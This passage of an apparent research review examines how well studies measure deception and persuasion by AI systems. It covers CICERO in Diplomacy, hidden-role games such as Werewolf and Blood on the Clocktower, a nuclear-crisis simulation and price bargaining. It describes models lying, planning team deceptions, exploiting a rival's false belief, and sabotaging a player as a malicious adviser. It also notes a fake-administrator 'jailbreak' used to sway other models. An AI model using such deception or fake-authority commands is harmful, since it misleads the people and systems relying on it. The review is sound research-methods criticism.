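To measure what the league had left unclear, Wongkamjan and colleagues ran 24 games, each with two to four people and copies of CICERO in the remaining seats. In total, people took 69 seats and CICERO took 99. The researchers recruited players from Diplomacy forums and paid them at least $70 for a game of about three hours. Unlike Meta, they told the players beforehand that a computer was playing, and asked them to guess which opponents it controlled.

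Players had ten minutes to negotiate each turn. People entered their plans before the talks, and the researchers used CICERO's logged intents as its plans. They then compared these plans with the messages and final orders to count persuasion and broken commitments. People also marked the messages they sent as truth, lie or neutral, and the ones they received as truth or lie.

CICERO won 20 of the 24 games. It held 59% of the seats, so it would have won about 14 if every player had been equally strong. Its advantage depended heavily on the country. When playing Austria, CICERO finished with an average of 7.9 supply centres, compared with 1.0 for people. For Italy, the averages were 4.1 and 3.9. Wongkamjan and colleagues note that CICERO's lead was smallest for countries that need careful coordination between fleets and armies.

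The results for negotiation were quite different:

| Who wrote to whom | Persuasion attempts that succeeded | Messages flagged as broken commitments |
|---|---|---|
| CICERO to a person | 10.9% | 0.76% |
| Person to a person | 21.1% | 1.5% |
| Person to CICERO | 8.6% | 1.2% |
| CICERO to CICERO | 7.0% | 0.57% |

People persuaded each other about twice as often as CICERO persuaded them. Both made an attempt in about 8% of their messages, so for each message sent to a person the chance of changing a move was roughly:

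CICERO: 0.08 × 0.109 ≈ 0.009

people: 0.08 × 0.211 ≈ 0.017

In a hundred messages, then, CICERO changed a human player's move about 0.9 times and a person did so about 1.7 times.

CICERO made up for some of this by writing more. It sent people 6,960 messages, while people sent each other 2,276. At the rates above, CICERO's messages changed about 60 human moves over the 24 games, and people's messages to each other changed about 40. CICERO played more of the seats, so the higher total doesn't make it the better negotiator. But a system that persuades poorly per message can still have a large total effect when writing messages takes it almost no effort.

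People may have ignored good suggestions from CICERO because it was a bot, so weak negotiating may not be the only reason for its low success rate. The players knew that bots were present and became good at spotting them. Wongkamjan and colleagues scored the players' guesses with an F-score, which combines the share of bots a player identified with the share of their accusations that were right, and equals 1 for perfect guesses. The average rose from 0.58 after the first turn to 0.81 by the end. The league players, who had not been warned about bots, may have been easier to persuade.

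The way CICERO chose its suggestions may also have lowered the figure. It recommended orders that, by its own predictions, the other player was already fairly likely to give. If the player had planned that order anyway, giving it could not count as persuasion. To the extent that the study counted such suggestions as attempts at persuasion, it made CICERO look less persuasive than a player who asks for surprising moves. Such suggestions may still be good diplomacy, since they can reassure an ally.

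### Broken promises and suspected lies

CICERO broke its commitments to people about half as often as people broke theirs to each other. The software flagged 53 of CICERO's 6,960 messages to people for broken commitments, and 35 of the 2,276 messages between people.

Many of these flags were wrong, as the precision of 0.51 implies. In the sample that Wongkamjan and colleagues checked, the software caught 20 of the 28 broken commitments an expert found and wrongly flagged another 19 messages. If the same share of flags were wrong in every kind of conversation, removing the false alarms would roughly halve both figures, and CICERO's rate would still be about half the human rate.

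The software may have made more false alarms on people's messages than on CICERO's. It sometimes misread short acceptances such as "Sure" and extracted a move that nobody had promised. People may have sent more of these replies, because CICERO had a filter against sending one very short message after another. Some of the gap could therefore come from writing style.

A more serious limitation is that the software looked only for promises about particular moves and checked back only to the previous message. In one game, a person playing Italy insincerely agreed to an alliance with CICERO's Turkey, and the software did not flag this because Italy had named no move. Lies about friendship and long-term plans are common in Diplomacy and may do more harm than a false promise about one fleet, but the study cannot show whether CICERO told fewer of these lies.

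Players, however, marked 14.4% of CICERO's messages as lies, compared with 7.1% of the messages they received from other people. In a survey after the games, players agreed in 45% of responses that human players had communicated transparently, but in only 17% that AI players had. One possible explanation is that people sensed a dishonesty that the software missed.

But people were very bad at recognising lies. In conversations between people, senders marked 45 of their messages as lies, and recipients suspected only five of these. Recipients suspected 162 messages in all, so 97% of their suspicions were wrong. Such suspicions are nearly useless as evidence that any particular message was deceptive.

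Players probably distrusted CICERO partly because they knew or guessed it was an AI and partly because it made mistakes. Brown and colleagues give an example from a test game in which CICERO, as Austria, asked Italy to move to Venice and later complained about the move. Italy protested that CICERO had suggested it. A human player who received such messages might well mistake the language model's inconsistency for a trick.

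CICERO seems to have fared better in the league, where people did not know a bot was playing. The Decoder reported Meta's claim that human players preferred to ally with it. Both findings can be true, since a message that looks like a friendly offer from a stranger can look like a trick when people know it came from a machine. They suggest that hiding an AI's identity could matter as much as the quality of its messages.

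People also lied more to CICERO than to each other. They marked 273 messages to CICERO and 45 messages to other people as deliberate lies. Wongkamjan and colleagues report these as 3.7% and 0.6% of all the messages people sent. They make up about 5.3% of the messages people sent to CICERO and 2.0% of those they sent to each other. The researchers think people lied more freely to CICERO because they believed it would not hold a grudge, and its design gave them some reason to believe that.

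People also often changed their minds honestly. In four games an expert classed 16 messages as deceptive, but the senders had marked only three of them as lies. Wongkamjan and colleagues explain that people sometimes make a promise sincerely and break it later. A broken promise is therefore weak evidence of an intention to deceive, for both people and CICERO. Broken promises are more useful for comparing how much other players could rely on people and on CICERO, and by this measure CICERO was more reliable in its promises about particular moves.

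### How much the talking helped it win

CICERO won often but persuaded weakly, which makes sense if it won mainly through its moves. Wongkamjan and colleagues tested this in 180 games between copies of CICERO. In every game, three of the seven copies could send messages and the other four stayed silent. Those three wrote ordinary English in 60 games, could exchange only information about game actions in another 60, and sent random messages from old games in the last 60.

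Exchanging only game actions was the best form of communication. It added an average of 0.2 supply centres compared with sending random messages (95% confidence interval −0.5 to 0.9), so the true effect could be zero. Starting as France instead of Russia, a mid-strength country, added 2.8 centres (2.0 to 3.6), about 14 times as much.

The comparison was with random messages, so it does not show that CICERO could have won just as easily in silence. In separate computer games, Brown and colleagues had an altered CICERO play against six ordinary copies. A version that sent no messages and ignored the ones it received scored 10.5%, whereas seven identical copies would average 14.3% each. Communication therefore improved CICERO's score, although some of the gain came from reading messages rather than sending them.

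Messages seemed to matter far more when CICERO played against six models that imitated human play. It scored 32.0% with messages and 13.7% without, and a version that sent about four times as many messages scored 50.4%. But the content of the messages made little difference, since CICERO did no worse when Brown and colleagues removed the intents that tied its messages to its plans. The imitation models had learned that players who exchange many friendly messages tend to cooperate, so any player could get their cooperation by sending a lot of messages. Results against such opponents are weak evidence of an ability to persuade people, who may find so many messages annoying.

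A Diplomacy win is therefore weak evidence of skill at manipulation. It shows that a system can choose good orders and get along with the other players well enough to survive. CICERO did both while persuading people half as often as they persuaded each other. Someone who saw only the 20 wins would probably have concluded that CICERO was persuasive, as some press coverage of the league result did. Wongkamjan and colleagues quote one newspaper that described CICERO as adept at "negotiation and trickery".

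Even the persuasion rate does not measure manipulation, since it would include fair advice such as CICERO's suggestion to Turkey about Serbia and Rome. Counting broken commitments is not enough either, because a false promise may not change what the victim does. To show that CICERO gained by deceiving someone, a study would have to link a false message to a change in the other player's orders and a benefit to CICERO. Wongkamjan and colleagues recorded most of this information but reported the rates separately.

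A fairer test of what language contributes to winning would keep the strategic program fixed against human opponents and change only the messages. Wongkamjan and colleagues planned a small version, in which CICERO would play five to ten more games against people with its messages limited mostly to information about moves. If it still won about as often, its conversation would be unlikely to explain its success. Later language models that play Diplomacy need the same kind of control before anyone treats their wins as a sign of skill at influencing others.

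## Language models in hidden-role and betrayal games

CICERO won most of its games without being very persuasive. Hidden-role games look like a better test of deception, because talk matters more in them and one side has to hide who it is. Researchers have had language models play tens of thousands of these games. But the games also reward deduction and teamwork, so a model can win often without being a good liar.

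### How a language model plays

Among Us is a game in which crewmates complete simple tasks around a map while one or more impostors secretly kill them. Milkowski and Weninger (2026), in *Deception and Communication in Autonomous Multi-Agent Systems*, built a version made entirely of text. It works like this:

1. The program gives each player a secret role and tells the model its goal, the rules and what it can see from the room it is in.
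2. The model writes a short summary of recent events and some private reasoning, then picks an action from a menu. It can move or do a task, and an impostor can also kill a crewmate in the same room.
3. When a player reports a body or calls an emergency meeting, the survivors exchange public messages for three rounds.
4. The survivors vote in private. The player with the most votes leaves the game, and everyone learns whether that player was an impostor.
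5. The crew wins by finishing its tasks or removing every impostor. The impostors win once they equal the crew in number.

In most studies, every player is a language model. This lets researchers read each player's private reasoning alongside its public messages, which they cannot do with human players.

The winner is the easiest thing to score, but researchers also record how long players survived, how they voted, which statements were lies and how many lies the others caught. Doerschuk-Tiberi, Yan and colleagues (2026) ran 31,472 games of Werewolf between eight models on Google's Game Arena platform, and in *Game Arena* they explain why some of these measures mislead. A player sometimes helps its team most by sacrificing itself, so scoring by survival time penalises some of the best play. Votes were nearly useless for telling the models apart, because the players settled on a target during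 the discussion and then voted with the group. A model that had worked out who the werewolf was might also vote for someone else to hide what it knew.

A speaker's role in Werewolf does not show whether a statement is deceptive, because werewolves often tell the truth and villagers can be sincerely wrong. *Tells of a Lying Machine* (Cui, Yang and colleagues, 2026) analyzed 5,404 public statements from 150 games of Chinese Werewolf among 12 models. Ordinary wolves used more words expressing certainty than ordinary villagers did, and also more words expressing uncertainty. Their language seemed more emotional too, but the difference almost vanished when the researchers removed one word, *tai* ("too"), from their dictionary. Five language models that judged one statement at a time guessed the speaker's side correctly 61% to 70% of the time, compared with 50% for chance. The study did not check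 whether any of the statements were false.

### Vague impostors in Among Us

Milkowski and Weninger ran 1,100 games with four to eight players, all of them copies of Llama 3.2, a model from 2024. They had another model, Gemini, sort the deceptive statements by type. Equivocation, meaning vague or noncommittal language that misleads, made up 91.2% of them. Only 2.2% were outright falsehoods and 0.7% concealed relevant facts, while the rest could not be classified. None of these types predicted who won, but the number of impostors and whether the crew voted anyone out both mattered a great deal.

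Milkowski and Weninger suggest that safety training discourages models from stating falsehoods but leaves them free to be vague. Their data also support a simpler explanation, that impostors rarely lied because they rarely asserted facts. When statements were sorted by purpose, about 98% of what impostors said was an attempt to get others to do something, such as checking a room, and only 1.7% asserted a fact.

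The boundary between the categories is also unclear. One example of equivocation is a player's claim to have been near a storage room but "didn't really see what happened". If that player had just killed someone there, the statement would be a lie.

Equivocation was more common in games with more ejections (a correlation of 0.57). Milkowski and Weninger interpret this as a response to growing suspicion. They may be right, but games with more ejections also have more meetings, which give players more chances to be vague.

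*Among Them* (Idziejczak et al., 2025) compared eight models in 640 games of a similar design, each with four crewmates and one impostor. The models came in pairs, each with a larger and a smaller model from the same developer, such as GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini. Size made no detectable difference to the number of wins (p = 0.991). Claude 3.5 Haiku, one of the smaller models, won the most games, 100 out of 150. GPT-4o won the fewest, mainly because it did badly as a crewmate.

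The researchers used another model to tag the conversations for 25 persuasion techniques. It found 22 of them, all but humour, sarcasm and self-deprecation. This is less sinister than it sounds, because the list includes fair methods, and appeals to logic were among the most common. The tags were also rough, as agreement with human annotators was only moderate (0.56 on a scale where 1 is perfect).

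Players who used more of these techniques won less often (a correlation of −0.237). This doesn't show that the techniques caused the losses, since players who were already under suspicion may have used more of them to defend themselves. Either way, as in Google DeepMind's experiments with people, the number of tactics used was a poor predictor of success.

Some impostors also carelessly revealed their role. One, playing as Dave, began a public message with "As Dave the impostor, I'll craft a response" before giving its alibi. Another player pointed this out, and the crew voted Dave out. Impostors gave themselves away like this in 31 of the 640 games, but the crew directly noticed in only eight. An impostor could therefore survive an open confession, and its survival would reflect the crew's failure to notice more than its skill at lying.

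### Scoring the liar separately from the listeners

*Deceive, Detect, and Disclose* (Costa and Vicente, 2025) introduces Mini-Mafia, a game designed to test these skills separately. It has four players: one mafioso, one detective and two villagers. During the game's only night, the mafioso always kills a villager and the detective always learns who the mafioso is. The three survivors talk for two rounds and then vote. The mafioso and the detective normally vote against each other, so the remaining villager decides the game.

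Costa and Vicente model the mafioso's chance of winning, p, as

logit(p) = v × (m − d)

where logit(p) is the natural logarithm of p/(1 − p). The score m measures how well the mafioso deceives, d how well the detective discloses the truth, and v how strongly the villager responds to the difference between them. Suppose the mafioso outscores the detective by 1. If v is 1, the mafioso wins 73% of games. If v is 2, it wins 88%, and if v is 0 the villager is guessing and the mafioso wins half.

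Costa and Vicente call v the villager's detection skill, but a high v helps the villager only when the detective is more persuasive than the mafioso. When the mafioso is more persuasive, a villager who responds more to the arguments is more likely to vote the wrong way.

They estimated the three scores for ten models from 14,000 games. They left some combinations of models out when fitting the formula, and it predicted the results for those combinations with a typical error of about 9 percentage points. Always guessing 50% gave a typical error of 18 points. The separate scores therefore seem to describe something real about how the models play these roles.

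Models differed widely as villagers. Grok 3 Mini voted for the mafioso 85.7% of the time, while Claude Sonnet 4 did so only 50.6% of the time. A mafioso facing Claude Sonnet 4 would therefore win about half its games however badly it lied. As the detective, Llama 3.1 8B did not reveal its role in 69.9% of its games, which left the villager with little information. Irrelevant details also affected results. Detectives did 7.1 percentage points better when they spoke last, and players named Bob did 2.2 points better than players named Diana.

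One transcript shows that a player can win without clearly having deceived anyone. Diana, the detective, said that Bob was the mafioso. Bob replied that her claim was suspiciously convenient. Alice, the villager, questioned Diana but finally said she was leaning towards believing her. Alice then voted against Diana, and Bob won. Either Bob had planted a doubt that Alice didn't express, or Alice's vote didn't follow from her reasoning.

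A researcher could learn more from such a case by asking every player what it believed after each statement. *WOLF* (Agarwal, Rana and colleagues, 2025) did this in 100 games of Werewolf. After each statement, the speaker privately reported whether it had been deceptive, and the other players recorded how suspicious they found it. With both reports, a researcher can distinguish lies that the other players believed from lies that they ignored.

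The design of Agarwal and colleagues' study is better than its results, which are inconsistent. In one place they report that werewolves deceived in 31% of turns, across 7,320 statements. Elsewhere they report 324 statements, of which the speakers called 69.4% deceptive. They also give an average of 32.4 statements per game, which would make about 3,240 in 100 games and matches neither total. We therefore can't tell from their figures how often models lie.

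Another problem with the self-reports is that villagers, who had no secret role to hide, called 71% of their statements deceptive in the smaller set, close to the werewolves' 76%. Agarwal and colleagues explain that villagers counted hedging and cautious omissions. Listeners judged statements correctly 52% of the time, less often than if they had called every statement deceptive. They got better at judging roles over a game, as average suspicion of werewolves rose from about 52% to 62% while suspicion of villagers stayed near 45%.

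In Game Arena, each game mixed different models on both teams, so a weak player could win because of its teammates. Doerschuk-Tiberi and colleagues therefore compared the models' win rates in each role, giving more weight to roles in which the models differed most. Gemini 3 Pro came first and did well both as a werewolf and on the village side. GPT-5 mini came last and did badly in every role. The best deceivers were also good at finding deceivers, which suggests that much of the difference between the models is in general ability at the game.

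The rules also had a large effect on who won. Doerschuk-Tiberi and colleagues had Gemini 3 Pro play all eight seats, 500 times under each set of rules. Under the standard rules, the village won 73.4% of games. Its Seer, who can learn other players' roles, could announce itself at once, and its Doctor could then protect the Seer every night. After the researchers banned repeated protection and made some smaller changes, the village won only 56.7%. The werewolves' win rate rose from about 27% to 43%, even though the same model played them under both sets of rules.

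The models ranked differently at poker on the same platform. GPT-5.2 won the most chips, while Gemini 3 Pro lost chips overall, partly because it folded too often. Bluffing with bets and lying in conversation are both deception, but skill at one evidently doesn't guarantee skill at the other.

### A conspiracy in Blood on the Clocktower

The most striking recent results come from Blood on the Clocktower, a more complicated relative of Mafia. Clocktower Radio's *How It Works* explains that every player has a unique role with special abilities, and that dead players can keep talking. Night killings and daytime votes work much as in Mafia, but the good team wins by executing one particular evil player, the Demon. Evil players can send each other private messages, and the good team's information may be false even when nobody is lying about it.

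The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel spent about $20,000 on having models play the game. In each of his 386 games, copies of one model made up the whole good team and copies of another made up the whole evil team. Patel (2026), in *The benchmark where AIs have to lie to win*, reports a gap of about 430 Elo points between Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, and GPT-6 Astra, released in September and the best player he tested. An Elo rating turns wins and losses into a score, and the gap between two scores predicts how often one player beats the other:

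win rate = 1 / (1 + 10^(−gap/400))

For a gap of 430, 10^(430/400) is about 11.9, so the stronger model should win about 11.9 games for each one it loses, a win rate of about 92% (11.9/12.9).

Patel also describes how Astra's evil team won a game against Claude Opus 5.5:

1. Harper, the Demon, pretended to be the Investigator, a good role that learns who the evil players might be.
2. Alex, an evil teammate with the role of Baron, privately suggested that Harper accuse Alex. The Baron's power helps the evil team even after the Baron dies, and Alex wrote, "I'm expendable".
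3. Harper made the accusation, and the good players executed Alex.
4. A good player with the role of Undertaker, which reveals the identity of an executed player, announced that Alex really had been the Baron. This player concluded that Harper's information was genuine.
5. Harper became the most trusted player at the table and killed the good players one by one until evil won.

The accusation against Alex was true, but Harper lied about how they knew it, and the good team made the lie more convincing by checking the accusation. Alex had written in advance that an Undertaker might see the Baron and strengthen Harper's claim, which shows that the evil team planned this. That is much better evidence of deliberate deception than anything in the Among Us studies. The good team also acted on the false belief by leaving Harper alone.

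In another game, an evil player controlled by Opus 5.5 realised that she would inherit the Demon's role if the Demon died. She joined the players calling for the Demon's execution, but added that if the game continued afterwards, they should execute Harper. Harper was the Saint, a good player whose execution makes evil win at once, and agreed that this was fair.

Patel picked these games because they impressed him, so they show what the models can do but not how often they do it. A model gains points both by deceiving on the evil team and by catching deceivers on the good team, so the 430 points don't measure deception alone. Astra could have gained many of them by detecting Opus 4.6's lies.

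Two models with almost the same overall rating may well differ in how well they deceive. Clocktower Radio, a separate leaderboard, rates Kimi K2.6 at 1747 and MiMo-V2.5-Pro at 1743. Kimi won 76% of its games as good and 74% as evil, while MiMo won 88% as good but only 58% as evil. Kimi played just 34 matches and MiMo 26, so some of this difference could be luck.

### Why Clocktower shows steep progress and Among Us did not

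The Among Us studies did not measure progress over time. Milkowski and Weninger used a single model and tested whether it won more often when it deceived in particular ways. Idziejczak and colleagues compared larger and smaller models from the same period. Their results don't rule out that a model from September 2026 would beat one from February.

The models in the Among Us studies were also much weaker. An impostor that posts its private instructions to itself for others to read is not going to carry out Harper's scheme, which depended on predicting what another player would find out and how the group would react. If deception only helps once a model can keep a story consistent for several days of play, a study of models from 2024 would find little benefit even if later models benefited a great deal.

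Teams probably also widen the gap. Patel's evil players were all copies of one model and could plan together, whereas the impostor in Idziejczak's games worked alone. A team of copies also magnifies small differences between models, because every player on it is slightly better. Game Arena's mixed teams shrink those differences. The Elo gap between its best and worst models was only 151 points, which corresponds to an expected win rate of about 70% for the best model when the two were on opposite sides.

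Clocktower also gives players more chances to use their skill. The good team has to work out who is lying from many pieces of unreliable information, whereas the crew in Among Us can win by finishing its tasks without catching anyone. Evil players in Clocktower also have more roles they can falsely claim.

No study has varied these factors one at a time, so how much each contributes is unknown. Testing the 2024 models on Clocktower, or the 2026 models on Among Us, would help separate the factors' effects. Still, the game rules alone don't easily explain the newer models' ability to plan a deception together.

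### Signals and actions in a simulated nuclear crisis

Hidden-role games tell some players to deceive, but deception was optional in the nuclear crises that Kenneth Payne of King's College London simulated for *AI Arms and Influence* (2026). Claude Sonnet 4, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Flash led rival nuclear powers through 21 crises, lasting 329 turns in total. On each turn, a model assessed the situation, predicted its rival's next action, and then chose a public signal of what it intended and a private action that did not have to match it. Its options ranged from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war.

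The models' actions matched their signals about 70% of the time. The rate was 50% for Gemini and between 72% and 75% for Claude and GPT-5.2. Claude's actions matched its signals 84% of the time when the stakes were low, but once the conflict reached nuclear levels, most of its actions were more aggressive than it had signalled. In one game it signalled nuclear posturing and then threatened a strategic nuclear strike.

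A mismatch alone could be a change of plan or a mistake, as it could with CICERO, but here the model's private reasoning provides further evidence. In a summary for general readers, *Shall we play a game?* (2026), Payne quotes Claude predicting that its rival expects more restraint and noting that "this dramatic escalation exploits that miscalculation". At that point, Claude knew that its rival had a false belief and acted to exploit it. It is less certain that Claude had been honest earlier in order to create that belief. Payne thinks so, but a model that became more aggressive as the crisis worsened would leave a similar record.

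One of GPT-5.2's games shows how easy it is to see a lie where there may not have been one. For 18 turns it showed restraint, often doing less than it had signalled. On the next turn it launched a large nuclear attack that Gemini had not expected. Payne describes this as exploiting a reputation. But GPT-5.2 had signalled the expanded nuclear campaign it chose that turn. The attack became all-out war because the simulation sometimes replaced a chosen action with a more extreme one, to imitate accidents. If anything misled Gemini, it was the earlier bluffs, and GPT-5.2 may have stopped being cautious only because it was about to lose the game at the deadline.

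Both sides chose their signals and actions independently on each turn, so a false signal could apparently influence a rival only on later turns. The simulation is therefore better evidence of how models manage a reputation than of whether a particular false message changed a rival's actions.

Aggression fits the pattern of wins better than dishonesty does. Claude's and GPT-5.2's actions matched their signals about equally often. Yet in crises without a deadline, Claude won all six of its games against other models and GPT-5.2 lost all four. With a deadline, GPT-5.2 won six out of eight and Claude won two out of six. The biggest change was that GPT-5.2 became willing to escalate further, and its typical peak rose from nuclear posturing to the brink of all-out war. These are small numbers of games, and the scenarios with deadlines also differed in other ways.

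Payne's crises are still better evidence of a propensity to deceive than a game of Mafia, because a model could act as it had signaled every time and still keep playing. However, the format made deception an obvious option by asking for a signal and an action separately.

### Separating deception from other causes of winning

A werewolf could win through a convincing lie, a good choice of victim, a partner's sacrifice or the villagers' own faulty reasoning. *Beyond Survival* (Song, Huang et al., 2025) points out that a player can make poor decisions and still win with strong teammates, and that a werewolf can stay hidden by repeating what everyone else says and contributing little.

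Researchers can rule out some of these explanations by changing one thing at a time. The forum post *hidden role games as a trusted model eval* describes swapping other models, one by one, into a table of GPT-5 mini players with known win rates. If a new model wins more often as the werewolf, its teammates and opponents can't be the reason, but it might still be winning by choosing better victims.

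Comparing games with and without conversation can help show how much of a model's success depends on what it says. Saba Imran had models play Coup, a card game about bluffing, under both conditions and found that they were 7.4% more likely to get away with a bluff when they could talk. GPT-5 models outperformed the others in both conditions, which suggests that part of their advantage did not come from what they said.

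The before-and-after comparison Wongkamjan and colleagues made in Diplomacy would be more direct. Researchers could privately ask each player how it intends to vote, before and after a message they know to be false, with a harmless message as the control. WOLF already records suspicion after every statement, so this would be easy to add, but none of the studies here report it.

Lying is part of the deceiver's role, so even better measurement would not show whether a model would choose to deceive without being assigned that role. *So Long Sucker* (2026), another test of four models, makes the pressure to deceive even more explicit, because the game's designers wrote the rules so that nobody can win without eventually betraying an ally. Harper's scheme is good evidence that GPT-6 Astra can plan a deception when given a deceiver's role, but very weak evidence that it would start one in an ordinary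 job. Models that play Diplomacy or bargain with each other have more freedom to be honest.

It is also unclear how well these results carry over to people. The victims in these studies were nearly all language models, including some that missed a written confession and one that did no better than chance after hearing from the detective. In one of the few comparisons with skilled humans, Song and colleagues took decisive moments from more than 80 televised games of Werewolf and asked models to pick the strategy that the best player had followed. About half of the models scored below 0.50. Those were 2025 models answering multiple-choice questions, so their scores are weak evidence of how Astra would do when playing against people.

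People might be harder to fool than language models because they notice strange phrasing, or easier because they can't keep track of every claim in a long game. Language models increasingly check each other's work, so an ability to deceive them could matter even if people turned out to be resistant. But an AI that needs a particular official's signature has to persuade a human, and a high rating against other models doesn't show whether it can.

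## Tests in which one AI tries to influence another

A win at Blood on the Clocktower can come from a good lie, a good teammate or a careless opponent. Some researchers have therefore stripped the contest down. They fix a situation, give one model a goal, and record what a second model, the counterpart, does after hearing from it. Then they run the same situation again with one change, such as a different method of persuasion or a different model doing the persuading. A comparison run without the attempt shows how often the counterpart would have acted that way regardless:

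effect = P(act | attempt) − P(act | no attempt)

If an AI reviewer approves a faulty piece of code 10% of the time on its own and 40% of the time after the code's author tries to influence it, the author's effect is 30 percentage points.

Replaying a fixed game situation with and without a message gives better evidence of influence than a win rate. CICERO could win because its armies were well placed, but in a fixed situation their positions are the same in every trial. Models are also convenient subjects because they can start the same turn a hundred times with no memory of earlier attempts. Once a human player has read a message, nobody can observe what that player would have done without it.

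### Turkey against six hostile powers

Duffy, Paech and colleagues (2025), in *Democratizing Diplomacy*, built software that lets ordinary language models play Diplomacy without special training. For their persuasion experiment, they froze a game in spring 1920, when Turkey held only four supply centres and all six other powers listed it as an enemy. The model playing Turkey had one negotiation phase to improve their attitude and was told which method to use: reason, a sincere apology, lies, an appeal to empathy, an appeal to fairness, or a "jailbreak", meaning a fake administrator's command to obey. Each method got 20 trials. Mistral-Small, a 24-billion-parameter model, played all six other powers.

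The powers rated each other on a five-step scale from enemy to ally, and an attempt succeeded if a power moved Turkey off "enemy" by any amount. Lies and apologies did markedly better than reason, empathy or fairness, but the size of the gaps is less certain. Duffy and colleagues give success rates of 31% for the fake command and 11% for lies, but also say the command worked about as well as the best ordinary method. Both statements can be true only if apologies worked nearly three times as often as lies.

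Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-R1 were the most successful persuaders, while GPT-4.1-mini had little success without the fake command.

The experiment measured how powers labelled Turkey, which is a weaker outcome than the orders they gave. A power could change Turkey's label from enemy to unfriendly and still invade it on the same turn. Calling the apology "sincere" is also odd, since the model was instructed to apologise.

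In full games, Duffy and colleagues used GPT-4o to identify the promises models made and check them against the orders that followed. By this count, Gemini 2.5 Flash broke 35% of its promises and Kimi K2 broke 51%. Many of these broken promises may reflect incompetence, because the count included any failure to deliver, deliberate or not. The models broke between 66% and 76% of their promises to support another unit, and support orders were also the type that models used least and often got wrong.

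The same games show that a score can be a poor measure of diplomatic skill. OpenAI's o3 kept unusually good relations with the other powers even as its army grew. It beat Kimi K2 by 3.1 points with messages switched off, but its lead fell to 0.65 points with messages on, too little to distinguish from zero. Duffy and colleagues suggest that o3 became less likely to attack powers it was friendly with.

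Li, Ng and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring Fine-Grained Negotiation Tactics of Humans and LLMs in Diplomacy*, examined which tactics correlate with success among human players. They used a language model to label messages from online games for eight tactics and compared the labels with the supply centres each player gained that game year. All eight tactics correlated with gains. The correlation was strongest for discussing specific moves (0.24), followed by building rapport (0.20), then reasoning and apologies (both 0.18).

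Among people, apologies showed no advantage over reasoning, whereas Mistral-Small responded to apologies and hardly at all to reasons. The comparison is loose, because a player who is already doing well may have more allies to talk to. But Li and colleagues also gave language models the situations from human games and found that the models used a different mix of tactics from people. Fine-tuning the models on human messages made their mix closer to people's. Conversations between models without this fine-tuning are therefore an unreliable guide to how people negotiate.

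### Bargaining over a price

Bargaining has a clearer outcome than a change of attitude, because it can be measured by what each side gets. In an early example, *Deal or No Deal?* (Lewis and colleagues, 2017), researchers at Facebook trained agents to divide a few items that were worth different amounts to each side. Without being programmed to do so, some agents feigned interest in an item they did not value so that they could later give it up as if making a concession.

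Miceli-Barone, Belle and Cohen (2026), in *Used Car Salesbots?*, tested whether misleading the other side pays. In their example, a seller can get $1.00 for a bag of rice elsewhere and a buyer can find one elsewhere for $2.00. Any price p between these limits leaves both better off:

buyer's gain = 2.00 − p

seller's gain = p − 1.00

For up to six rounds, the buyer and seller each sent a message and named a price at the same time. They traded at the midpoint between their prices once the buyer's bid reached the seller's asking price. In some runs both sides knew each other's limit, and in others only one did. Game theory predicts that a side that alone knows the other's limit will take most of the gain.

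With all five models, the side that knew more did worse. When two copies of Claude Sonnet 4.6 bargained and only the seller knew both sides' limits, the seller got 29% of the available gain and the buyer got 70%. When both knew the limits, they split the gain almost evenly. The informed side did worse even though it tried to mislead the other. GPT-5.2, acting as judge, gave informed models average honesty ratings between 1.0 and 1.3 on a scale from 0 to 4, where 1 means misleading but technically true. In one case, a seller whose real limit was $1.29 presented $1.95 as a fair price.

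Miceli-Barone and colleagues think the uninformed side did well because it opened with an extreme price and the informed side drifted towards it. Misleading statements did not secure the larger share, but they may still have helped. The experiment varied what each side knew but not how honest it was, so a truthful seller might have done even worse.

The researchers then trained a smaller model, Qwen3-8B, with rewards for profit alone. Training it as a seller raised prices by 35% to 47% of the available gain, depending on the training method, and lowered its honesty rating by up to 0.72 points. In one version the average price exceeded the buyer's limit, so the buyer lost money by agreeing. These results don't show that the drop in honesty caused the higher profit. When Miceli-Barone and colleagues trained one model to play both sides, its messages stayed bland while it proposed more aggressive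 numbers.

In *PieArena* (Zhu, Cui and colleagues, 2026), 13 models negotiated in scenarios from business-school courses. Models that lied more than their counterparts took slightly more of the joint gain, about 1.9 percentage points for each standard deviation in the difference. Lying may not have caused this, since the models that lied more may also have been bargaining harder in other ways. Grok 4 got competitive results with a lying rate of only 11%, compared with 40% for Gemini 3 Pro.

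How much a model lied depended heavily on what it was negotiating. Claude Sonnet 4.5's lie rate was 23% when it could trade off several issues and 50% when it was negotiating only price. Zhu and colleagues suggest that negotiators haggling over price rely on claims nobody can check, such as a quote from a rival. A single lie rate for a model is therefore hard to interpret without knowing the setting.

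OpenAI used two simpler contests between models in its safety testing in 2024 and 2025. In MakeMePay, one model plays a con artist and tries to get money from another, which has been told it has $100 that it may give away. In MakeMeSay, one model tries to get another to say a secret codeword without the other guessing what the word is. Both contests have a specific target and a hidden goal, which many games lack. However, the target has little to lose in either one. Saying an ordinary word does the target no harm, and a model with money to give away has no strong reason to keep it. The payment rate can also mislead, since a con artist who asks for $2 will succeed more often than one who asks for $50.

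### An adviser who wants the player to fail

An AI has a better reason to resist bad advice when following it would ruin its own task. In *Under the Influence*, Robinson, Oktar and colleagues (2026) used Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto goal squares but cannot pull them, so one wrong push into a corner can make the puzzle unsolvable. One model played, with a limit of twice as many moves as the best solution needed, while another model sent it suggestions. The researchers told some advisers to help the player and others to make it fail.

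The researchers gave the adviser the correct solution, so a model that was bad at Sokoban could still sabotage the player competently. They also discarded cases that could not show influence, so a malicious adviser got credit only when the player failed a puzzle it could solve without advice.

| Model | Puzzles solved alone | As malicious adviser: solvable puzzles the player failed | As player: puzzles solved despite malicious advice |
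|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 100% | 73% | 88% |
| Grok 4 Fast | 98% | 55% | 24% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 78% | 61% | 29% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 58% | 59% | 30% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 28% | 43% | 32% |

The last column leaves out puzzles that the player failed both alone and with advice. Its values are derived from Robinson and colleagues' vigilance scores, which are calculated by subtracting failures from successes.

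Skill at the puzzles gave Grok 4 Fast almost no protection against a malicious adviser. It could solve nearly every puzzle without help, but it failed about three-quarters of them with the adviser. Telling players that the adviser might be hostile helped Gemini 2.5 Pro a great deal and Grok 4 Fast much less.

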